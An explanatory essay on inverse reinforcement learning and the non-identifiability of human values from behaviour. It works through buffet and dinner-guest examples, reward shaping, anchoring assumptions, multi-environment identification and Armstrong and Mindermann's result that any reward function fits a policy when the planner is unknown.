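# Why behaviour alone cannot reveal human values, and whether more capable AI changes this

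## What does it mean to infer someone's values from their behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means reasoning from what people do to what they want. Economists try it with job choices and shopping records, health researchers with doctors' treatment decisions, and AI researchers with logs of people driving or clicking, often hoping to build systems that pursue what their users want. People also do this every day with friends and strangers, mostly without noticing that it requires assumptions.

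Suppose a woman at a buffet takes the cake and leaves the salad. We can infer that she prefers cake only if we assume that people at buffets take what they most want. She may have promised herself a salad that morning and given in when she saw the cake. She may have wrongly believed that the salad contained nuts. Or she may have left the last portion of salad to be polite. Her choice fits all of these explanations, which differ in what she wanted and how that led her to take the cake.

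The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a polite guest at an acquaintance's dinner. The fruit basket holds only one apple, and she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. An observer who saw only this dinner, and who assumed that guests take what they like best, would conclude that Erna prefers nothing to an apple. Seeing her take the apple at a second dinner, where there was also an orange, would suggest a mistake, but the observer would have to think of politeness to explain it. Even then, the observer wouldn't know whether politeness is one of the things Erna wants or a habit that keeps her from getting what she wants.

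### Policies, rewards and planners

A few terms help make this precise. Most follow *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which prompted much of the recent debate.

A policy is a complete description of what someone does, or how likely they are to take each action, in every situation, including situations that never come up, such as choosing food at a buffet with their doctor in the queue. It doesn't describe what they want. A situation can include the past, so someone who tires of cake after eating it three days in a row still has a single policy.

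A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the person values taking that action in that situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Here, the reward function formally represents a person's values, which need not be selfish. People's choices also express concern for others, views about justice and loyalty to traditions, and the numbers can reflect all of these.

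A rationality model describes how a person turns values into actions, including their biases and errors. In formulas, it is called the planner. For example, one planner chooses whatever brings the most reward over a lifetime, another considers only the next five minutes, and a third takes the sweetest thing within reach regardless of the rewards.

Put a planner and a reward function together and out comes a policy:

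policy = planner(reward), or in symbols π = p(R).

The two together make a planner-reward pair, which is compatible with a policy if the equation holds. Give cake a reward of 1 and salad 0, add the planner that picks the higher number, and the woman takes the cake. Now give salad 1 and cake 0, and add the planner that grabs the sweetest thing within reach. She takes the cake again. Behaviour shows an observer the left side of the equation, while both terms on the right are unknown, and changes in one can make up for changes in the other. (They can do so completely: for any reward function at all, some planner yields the observed policy.)

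### Assuming the planner

The usual way to deal with two unknowns is to assume one of them. Economists did this first, using an idea that was meant for something else. When Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938, he hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). He meant to build the theory on purchases and leave out hidden wants. Later economists have mostly treated purchases as evidence of preferences instead, provided that the purchases are consistent with one another.

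The best-known test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks X when Y is available should never pick Y over X when both are available again. Erna fails this test because she takes the apple over nothing when there is an orange in the basket, but takes nothing over the apple when there isn't. Her choices aren't muddled, though, since an apple and the last apple are different things to her. An economist has to decide whether to count them as two goods before the axiom is useful.

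Some economists would say that this account gives too much weight to what goes on in Erna's head. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that "standard economics does not address mental processes", and on a strict version of their view a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices. That position is consistent, and it may be enough for forecasting the demand for apples. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. A student picks a degree for what she expects it to lead to, and with the same wants but different expectations, she would pick a different one. The strict view also creates a more practical problem for anyone who wants to build a helpful machine, because if choosing and wanting are the same thing, nobody ever makes a mistake and the machine has little to help with.

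In machine learning, ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that a programmer has written. Writing one is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard for cleaning a table. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Stuart Russell with posing the reverse problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell offered methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended these methods for modelling how humans and animals learn and for giving artificial agents a reward function. Their abstract defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes from the start that the agent plans optimally.

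### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the general name for methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The input is a record of situations and actions, such as a driver turning left at a particular junction in particular traffic. The method also needs information about how actions change the situation, either from a model of the environment or from the recorded transitions. The researcher assumes the planner, and the method outputs a reward function.

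Many methods start with a guessed reward function and compute how a person with those rewards and the assumed planner would behave. They compare this prediction with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess, and repeat until the two match as closely as possible. This can work at a very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps data, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. The method probably works well here partly because most drivers know their destination and choose routes to reach it.

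Nobody behaves optimally every time, of course, so researchers usually assume a planner with some noise in it. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely, so that errors are random and not systematic. Write Q(s, a) for the total value of taking action a in situation s, later consequences included. Then

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

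where the sum runs over every available action b, and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose cake is worth 2 to the woman at the buffet and salad 1. With σ = 1 she takes the cake 73 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.25 it is 98 per cent, and with σ = 10 she is close to tossing a coin.

IRL uses the formula in reverse, working from choices to values. If she chooses cake over salad on 731 evenings out of 1,000, the logarithm of the odds is ln(731/269), or almost exactly 1. With σ set at 1, this means cake is worth about one unit more to her than salad.

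Boltzmann rationality assumes that whatever a person picks more often is what she values more, so if she usually picks cake over salad, the method has to conclude that she values cake more. It would give the same estimate of her preference, with the same confidence, if she had sworn off cake and given in on 731 evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that noisy rationality has this problem in general, because people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and a mistake that someone keeps repeating distorts the inference.

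The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. Economists use the same formula in models of dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust helped to develop in the 1980s. In their version, the person always picks the best option, and her choices look random only because she has passing reasons that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, known as maximum-entropy IRL, she values randomising for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that both versions predict exactly the same record of situations and actions when their scales match. So when the woman takes the salad for once, no statistical test on that record can show whether she had a reason that evening.

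### Too little data, or the wrong kind

There are two quite different ways of being unsure about someone's reward function, and it is easy to run them together.

One is estimation error, which shrinks with more data. For example, someone can estimate a coin's bias by flipping it repeatedly. If the coin is roughly fair, the estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 flips, 0.5 points after 10,000, and 0.05 points after a million.

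The other problem is non-identifiability. The simplest example is trying to find x from the equation x + y = 10. Measuring the 10 more precisely or using a faster computer wouldn't help, because the equation doesn't contain enough information to determine x. Finding x requires another fact, such as y = 3. In the problem of inferring values, the policy corresponds to the 10, and the reward function and the planner correspond to x and y.

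A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. It is partially identified if unlimited data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single value. For example, if we know only that x + y = 10 and that neither x nor y is negative, x could be anything from 0 to 10. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data, so the data cannot favour either of them.

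Rawat and Rust ask whether a person's preferences and beliefs can be uniquely recovered from their policy. Without further restrictions they cannot, even when the person is rational apart from noise. Kang stresses that this is a property of the model, not of a particular estimator, so a better estimator does not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann separate estimation error from non-identifiability by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer can predict every action perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching, so any remaining doubt about the reward function comes from non-identifiability.

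Real studies have both problems at once, and using more data to solve one can hide the other. After a million evenings at the buffet, an analyst would know how often the woman takes cake to within about 0.04 of a percentage point, but would know no more than before about whether she wishes she hadn't. The very narrow error bar might make people think otherwise.

### Why prediction is not enough

A system can predict everything a person will do without knowing what she values. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and promises to learn her preferences and stock the kitchen to suit them. Suppose it belongs to the woman from the buffet and predicts her perfectly, so there is cake in the house every time she is about to eat some. If she values cake more than salad, the pantry serves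 her well. If she values salad more but can't resist what is in front of her, the pantry is helping her act against her own values, and it should have stocked salad instead. Its predictions are equally accurate in both cases.

The authors think such situations are very common. A recommender system predicts clicks, which its designers hope will show what people prefer, but people also click mindlessly. An algorithm that stands in for a radiologist predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, sometimes when tired, although its designers hoped to capture what radiologists would conclude on reflection.

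Imitation has the same problem. Copying someone's policy is attractive because a program can do it without assuming that the person acts well, but it copies the person's errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann list cases in which researchers would rather have the reward function, including when the machine has to do better than the human. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, describes a common three-step plan for AI: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better by those preferences. He points to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one the system is learning from. "Better" has to mean better by the person's own reward function, so the system must know which of her actions were mistakes. A mistake is a case where her planner failed to maximise her reward function, so to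 find one the system needs to know both the planner and the reward function, not just the policy.

Asking her what she wants would help, but her answer is also behaviour. It depends on what she wants, how well she knows herself, and how much she minds admitting to the cake. To infer what she wants from what she says, the pantry needs a model of how her wants lead to her answers, just as it needs a model of how they lead to the rest of her behaviour.

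A more capable AI system can reduce estimation error by collecting more records, predicting people more accurately and running the IRL loop faster, but none of this obviously supplies the missing second equation. Armstrong and Mindermann go further, arguing that current IRL methods cannot establish a reasonable reward function for a human "no matter how powerful they become", unless someone builds in assumptions that observation cannot supply.

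The argument concerns a system that has little evidence besides behaviour. A very capable system might also draw on extensive knowledge of psychology and neuroscience, and might make better assumptions than its designers would. It would also be better at acting on its conclusions, whether right or wrong. An automated pantry that is wrong about what its owner wants might buy too much cake, but a far more powerful system with the same mistaken view could rearrange much more of her life around it. We therefore need to ask whether a more capable system can get around the limit on what behaviour reveals and, if it can't, whether the choice of assumptions matters more as the system grows more powerful.

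## How much stays unknown if the person is assumed to be rational?

Suppose an observer knows that a person is rational, apart perhaps from Boltzmann noise, and has watched her long enough to know her whole policy. The observer also knows the dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next situation, and the discount factor, a number b between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of waiting. With b = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An observer would rarely know this much, but still couldn't work out the reward function, the only part left unknown.

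### Counting the unknowns

If there are |S| situations and |A| actions available in each, a reward function consists of |S||A| numbers. A policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. With 1,000 situations and 4 actions, the observer has to infer 4,000 numbers from 3,000. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this count as the intuitive reason why one number per situation always stays undetermined.

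Economists had met the problem much earlier. In 1987 John Rust extended the standard model of one-off choices to choices with lasting consequences, such as when to replace a bus engine. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backwards from such choices. With the noise level σ set to 1,

ln π(a|s) − ln π(c|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and Q is an action's total value, as before. The buffet calculation, which made cake worth about one unit more than salad, is a simple case of this formula. It gives differences between actions in the same situation, but not how good the situation is as a whole. And because Q adds the immediate reward to everything that follows, a difference in Q could come from either.

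Setting σ to 1 also hides that we cannot separate the noise level from the scale of the rewards by observing choices, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The woman at the buffet would choose cake equally often if she valued it by 1 unit more with σ = 1 or by 10 units more with σ = 10.

An observer learns less from a perfectly rational person than from one who makes Boltzmann errors. If she always takes the better option, her choices show which option is better but not by how much. They even fit a reward function that gives every action the same reward, since every policy is then optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a program looking for any reward function that fits may return a degenerate answer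 like this. Boltzmann errors are informative because they are rarer when they lose more reward, so from here on we assume the person makes them.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The leftover freedom has a simple form. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward function

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + b·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation and E averages over the places where a might lead. Whatever h is, r_h produces exactly the same policy as r.

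To see why, imagine a building that pays people on their way into each room and charges them once they are inside. The woman receives b·h(s′) on her way into room s′ and pays h(s′) one step later. She discounts a charge one step away to b times its size, so the payment and the charge cancel. That leaves only the charge for her current room, h(s), which she pays whatever she does. Every Q in that room falls by h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do her choices.

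This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002, for the economists' models, that two reward functions give the same choice probabilities only if some h connects them. Cao and colleagues proved the equivalent result for the machine-learning version. This agrees with the count, since h has one value per situation. Part of this freedom is harmless, because an h that is the same in every situation just adds a constant to every reward.

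An analyst can even write down one of the fitting rewards without thinking about the person at all:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s).

At the buffet, where the woman takes cake 73 per cent of the time, using the logarithm of each choice's probability as its reward gives cake −0.31 and salad −1.31. The Boltzmann formula exponentiates these rewards, which recovers the original probabilities. This still works if she plans ahead, because every situation has the same value. In these models that value is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions, and here the sum is just the probabilities added up, so the value is ln 1 = 0. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator". It fits any Boltzmann policy perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward function is the right one.

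### A change that separates them

A small example shows when the choice of h matters. Let b = 0.9. In the starting situation, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to X, while action B gives 0 and leads to Y. X and Y last forever and give no reward. A is therefore better by 1, and the person takes it 73 per cent of the time.

If h(Y) = 10 and h = 0 everywhere else, the reward for A is still 1. The reward for B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for each step in Y becomes 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. A reward of −1 at every step forever is worth −10 when it starts, or −9 one step earlier, when B is chosen. B is therefore worth 9 − 9 = 0 in total, and A is again better by 1.

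Under the original reward, which we can take to be the true one, she mildly prefers doing A and doesn't care where she ends up. Under the rival reward, she would much rather do B, but she avoids it because it leads somewhere she strongly dislikes. The two rewards describe very different preferences but produce identical behaviour in this environment.

Suppose the destinations swap, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. With the true reward, A is still better by 1, so the person still takes A 73 per cent of the time. With the rival reward, A is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and B is worth 9, so B is better by 17 and the person takes A about once in 24 million choices.

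Rawat and Rust give a practical example. If engineers infer a reward function from city driving without separating drivers' preferences from the way city traffic works, a car that follows that reward function may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside.

The swap causes a problem because the reward of 9 is attached to action B itself. It made sense when B led to Y, but it stays at 9 when B leads somewhere else. Ng and colleagues instead attached rewards to complete transitions, such as "B, ending in Y", and shaping then leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use this broader kind of reward, and argue that it reveals structure that the narrower kind misses. It doesn't solve the observer's problem, because nobody has yet seen B lead to X, so the reward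 for that transition could be anything.

### Predictions that survive

Many predictions don't depend on h. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. This is because the amount subtracted for the starting situation is the same for all policies. An analyst can therefore use ln π as a stand-in reward and correctly calculate how much better one policy is than another. The analyst can also predict how the person would choose, and how much she would lose, if an option were removed, for example from a website or a menu of medical treatments.

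The example gives a feel for what survives and what doesn't.

| Change | With the true reward | With the rival reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A better by 1 | A better by 1 |
| B pays 2 more | B better by 1 | B better by 1 |
| B's reward doubles | A better by 1 | B better by 8 |
| Discount factor falls to 0.5 | A better by 1 | B better by 7 |
| Destinations swap | A better by 1 | B better by 17 |

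A fixed bonus is safe if the analyst knows what it is worth to the person, but doubling is unsafe because the amount it adds depends on the starting value. Doubling 0 adds nothing, while doubling 9 adds 9.

Rawat and Rust also cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who found that predictions of behaviour and welfare can change with the assumptions used to fix the reward function, but that important classes of prediction do not. How much the ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward function is used for. If the woman at the buffet is rational, the smart pantry could learn from her record what she would lose if it stopped stocking cake, but not how much cake she would eat if a pill removed the calories, because the pill would change what eating cake leads to.

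### Assuming that one reward is known

To make predictions of that kind, the observer has to determine h. Economists usually do this by assuming that the reward of one action in every situation, called the anchor action, is already known. This supplies |S| extra numbers, exactly as many as were missing.

Kang sets out the calculation. The Hotz–Miller formula gives the difference in Q between each action and the anchor. Writing V(s) for the value of situation s, the anchor's known reward then gives one equation per situation:

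V(s) = r(s, anchor) + b·E[V(s′)] − ln π(anchor|s),

where s′ is the situation that follows the anchor action. There are as many equations as unknown values, and because b is less than 1 they have exactly one solution. Once V is known, so is every Q, and subtracting b·E[V(s′)] from Q(s, a) leaves the reward r(s, a).

In the example, an observer who knows that B has a reward of 0, and that staying in X or Y has a reward of 0, correctly finds that A has a reward of 1. Suppose instead the observer knows the rewards for A and X but wrongly believes that every step in Y has a reward of −1. The same calculation then gives B a reward of 9, which is the rival reward. Both results fit the record perfectly, so the observer could not detect the error from it.

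Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". These views don't really conflict. Any set of anchor values allows a perfect fit, so behaviour can't show which values are wrong, but wrong values start to matter when the dynamics change.

Sometimes the anchor is quite believable. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) assume that a reader who quits a serialised story gets nothing more from it, good or bad. Their model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behaviour in a field experiment. That is good evidence for the model as a whole, but it would be weaker evidence for the anchor if the experiment changed only something that the ambiguity doesn't affect, such as a fixed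 price.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward of some reference policy in each situation is also enough, which is a looser anchor than knowing the reward of a single action. That average might come from separate data that include rewards.

### Restricting what the person can care about

Another option is to allow only certain kinds of reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from one place to another, either because it likes the destination or because it dislikes where it was. Among the rewards that fit the behaviour, they prefer those that rarely change over time, or those that combine only a few features. For a driver, the features might be travel time, distance and tolls. A short list leaves fewer numbers to find, but if the driver also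 cares about scenery, which isn't on the list, the method will attribute her detours to the features that are.

Machine-learning researchers often assume that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) made this assumption for a simulated four-legged "ant". After they disabled two of its legs, a policy trained by imitation failed completely, but the reward function they had inferred allowed the ant to learn a new crawling gait. Kang lists four conditions for the guarantee behind this method: rewards that ignore actions, deterministic dynamics, enough connections between situations, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any one of these is missing, the shaping ambiguity returns.

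The restriction works badly for the person in the example, who simply likes doing A. An observer who allows only rewards for situations must explain her choice by the destinations, and concludes that X gives 1/9 more reward per step than Y. This fits her choice perfectly, since an extra 1/9 per step forever is worth 10/9 on arrival, or 1 when discounted back one step. After the swap, the observer expects her to prefer B by 1, but she still prefers A by 1. People do care about actions as well as outcomes, for instance when they keep a promise, so ruling this out to get a unique answer is risky.

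### How much does she care about the future?

So far the observer has known the discount factor. If b is unknown too, the reward ln π shows how bad things get. It makes every situation worth zero, so it fits equally well with b = 0.9, b = 0.5 or b = 0. A woman who plans decades ahead and a woman who never thinks past the next step can leave exactly the same record. (So can two women with different beliefs about where their actions lead.)

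Most studies assume a value for b. Rawat and Rust cite Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020), who showed that certain restrictions on rewards can identify b if the person's beliefs about the consequences of her actions are correct. Roughly, suppose an analyst knows that two options give the person the same reward now but that one has better prospects next year. If she picks that one more often, the prospects must be the reason, and how much more often she picks it shows how heavily she weighs the future. Even then, the equation for b can have more than one solution, for example when better prospects next year are followed by worse ones.

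### Watching the same person in different environments

An observer can replace some of these assumptions with more observations of the right kind. In the example, a few choices after the swap would be enough to tell the true reward from the rival.

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments in which to watch a perfectly rational person. With suitable environments, the observer can find the person's reward for each situation, up to scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough if the person's choices have Boltzmann noise. Each environment leaves |S| unknown values, for a total of 2|S|. The same reward function must fit both environments, which gives |S||A| equations. If the environments' dynamics differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to an added constant.

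Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether the two sets of dynamics differ enough. The test arranges the dynamics in a matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1.

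Observing behaviour under different discount factors can identify the rewards, as observing it under different dynamics can, provided that the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues, in which observing people with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. In practice, getting different discount factors usually means observing different people, so the observer has to assume that they want the same things. Following one person through different environments seems safer, although what she wants has to stay the same.

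A deadline can also help, because on the last day she has little or no future to consider and her choices mostly reveal immediate rewards. Comparing those choices with her earlier ones reveals the rest. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify an unchanging reward function this way from a single environment, if the observer knows what she gets at the end and her actions lead to a varied enough mix of situations.

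The two-destination example fails the test of Rolland and colleagues, because the rank is 4, not the required 5. Her choices before and after the swap show that the reward for A is 1 higher than for B and that X and Y have equal rewards. They don't show whether the starting situation is pleasant compared with X and Y, because she always leaves it at once and can never return. But the starting situation's reward doesn't affect how she chooses between A and B, wherever they lead. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that rewards learned in two environments can be good enough to find an optimal policy in a third, even if they are not fully identifiable.

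They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. If part of the situation changes entirely by itself, like the weather, the observer can't identify how much the person likes it. She might love sunshine, but nothing she does makes the sun come out, so her choices don't show it. This doesn't matter until someone offers her a way to change the weather or move somewhere sunnier.

All these results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. When the observer has only a limited record of behaviour, environments that differ only slightly are not much use. Suppose that in the second environment A and B lead to their usual destinations 99 per cent of the time and swap for the remaining 1 per cent. The observer has to infer how she values X compared with Y from a tiny change in her behaviour. An error of 0.1 in measuring that change becomes an error of 5 in the answer,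 whereas it would be only 0.05 if the destinations swapped every time, even though the rank is the same in both cases.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use principal angles to measure how different two environments are. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to a reward function leaves it equally consistent with the behaviour in every environment, so the second smallest is the one that matters. The larger it is, the better the inferred reward function works in new environments. When the aim is only to reuse a reward function in a nearby environment, similarity helps instead. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026),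 if the largest angle between two environments is small enough, a reward function learned in one is guaranteed to transfer to the other.

Variety among people can also help. Kim and colleagues consider several imperfect demonstrators with the same true rewards and a known limit on how far each falls short of the best policy. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator does enough things the others did not and does them nearly optimally. So when the planner is known, more varied observations can reduce the ambiguity. A few hundred choices between A and B after the swap would help, while another million with the same destinations would not.

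## Why can any values fit if the person's rationality is unknown?

So far we have assumed that the woman at the buffet is rational apart from random slips. If she is, observing her in a few well-chosen environments could remove most of the doubt about what she values. But people also procrastinate, misjudge odds and eat cake they have sworn off. What can an observer learn about her values without assuming anything about how she plans?

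In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their *Occam's razor* paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) place no restriction on the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy can therefore score badly by that same reward function. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that there are finitely many situations and actions. To keep the proofs short, they also assume that each policy has a single action for each situation, but the results also hold for people who learn as they go.

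As before, the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer must now identify the person's own planner and reward function among all the pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

### Every reward function fits

Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π.

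If the woman takes the cake, an observer can claim that she values salad far more than cake, or that she would most like to drop her plate on the floor. Either claim fits her behaviour if the observer also assumes a planner that has her take the cake whatever her values are.

We can see what her choice rules out by simplifying the buffet to two possible reward functions and the four possible planners that turn a reward function into a choice.

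| Planner | If she values cake more | If she values salad more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks what she values more | Cake | Salad |
| Picks what she values less | Salad | Cake |
| Always picks cake | Cake | Cake |
| Always picks salad | Salad | Salad |

Four of the eight planner-reward pairs predict that she takes the cake. Seeing her take it therefore eliminates the other four, including both that use the always-salad planner. Two of the remaining pairs are in the cake column and two are in the salad column, so an observer who started with no opinion about her planner or her reward still has no reason to think she values one food more than the other. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the policy restricts the planner slightly, since the planner must produce the observed behaviour under some reward function, but doesn't restrict the reward function at all.

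### Three degenerate explanations

Some of the pairs that fit are too strange for anyone to propose as an account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann focus on three of these, because an observer can build them for anyone from the policy alone.

One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the woman wants nothing. She takes the cake the way a knee jerks when a doctor taps it, and she does everything else the same way.

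Another uses a greedy planner, which picks whatever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. At the buffet this means 1 for cake and 0 for salad, which looks like an ordinary fondness for cake. But if she boards the wrong bus or leaves her keys in the door, the reward function gives 1 to those actions too. She never makes a mistake under this explanation, because the observer has treated everything she does as what she values. The previous section derived the reward ln π from her behaviour in much the same way.

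The remaining pair reverses the greedy one. The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Cake is worth −1 and salad 0, so she takes the cake. On this reading, she also hates going to bed and answering her friends' calls, and does both because she always picks the worst option.

All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but they would lead a machine to do very different things for her. A smart pantry that used the zero reward would have no reason to stock one food over another. With the greedy pair, it would stock cake, and a more general assistant would help her onto the wrong bus. With the reversed pair, the assistant would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

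### Reversing a sensible explanation

An observer can reverse any other pair as well, including a sensible one. For a planner p, define a new planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R).

The new planner flips the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would have done. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a sensible observer thinks the woman is short-sighted. Eating the cake is worth 0.3 to her at the time and −0.5 the next morning, for a total of −0.2, while salad is worth 0 throughout. Her planner counts the next morning at only half its value, so the cake seems worth 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 to her and she takes it, which is a mistake by her own values.

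In the reversed account, the cake is worth −0.3 at the time and 0.5 the next morning, for a total of 0.2. Her planner picks the option with the lowest score and still counts the next morning at half its value. The cake scores −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, below the salad's 0, so she takes the cake. Its full value is higher than the salad's, so she was aiming for the worse option and missed it because she was short-sighted.

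In the reversed account, her mistake becomes a success. An assistant that trusted the sensible account would offer to keep cake out of the house, while one that trusted the reversed account would keep it stocked. Both accounts describe her short-sightedness in equal detail and fit her behaviour equally well.

### Why more environments don't help

Swapping the destinations of A and B exposed the rival reward in the previous section, but the same test fails here. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the reversed pair makes A worth −1 and assumes the person seeks the lowest total reward. She therefore prefers A both before and after the swap. If she makes Boltzmann errors, the reversed planner makes actions with lower reward exponentially more likely, and she takes A 73 per cent of the time in both cases.

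Write p(R, M) for the policy that a planner p produces for a reward R in environment M. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward gives (−p)(−R, M) = p(R, M) for every M. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore predict the same actions in every environment, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart.

This is a different problem from the two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already named. Representational unidentifiability comes from the way we write rewards down. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, changes the units and leaves a rational person's behaviour the same in every environment. Amin and Singh consider this superficial. (They also include here the reward function that is the same everywhere.)

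Experimental unidentifiability comes from watching the person in too few environments. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y it passes on the way. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is worth something to it, and the experimenter learns roughly how much compared with x.

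An experimenter with full control over the environment can measure the reward of every situation, provided the agent picks what it values more. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations through a series of pairwise choices. The agent then chooses between staying in some other situation and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the gamble is worth as much to the agent as staying. The procedure needs few environments because each one can test many situations at once. With an agent that always picked what it valued less, the procedure would take just as long and show no sign of a problem, but it would return the agent's values reversed.

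Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the person is. This ambiguity can be hard to believe in, because in everyday life we learn what people want by seeing them in different circumstances. In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his confidence that he will win, and be calling to flatter him. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. We could try to find out which motive she has by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is certain to win, most of us would conclude that she wants the money.

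That conclusion is almost certainly right, but it assumes that Alice acts to get what she wants. If she wanted Bob to win but reliably did the opposite of what she wanted, she would also call.

### How badly could a guess turn out?

Suppose a pantry can stock either cake or salad, but not both. One is worth +1 to its owner and the other −1, and the designers have no idea which is which. If the pantry always stocks cake and cake turns out to be worth −1, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the pantry flips a fair coin, the expected value is 0, so the regret is 1 whichever food is the good one.

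Any other odds make the worst-case regret larger. If the pantry stocks cake with probability q, the regret is 2 − 2q when cake is the good food and 2q when salad is. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q = 1/2.

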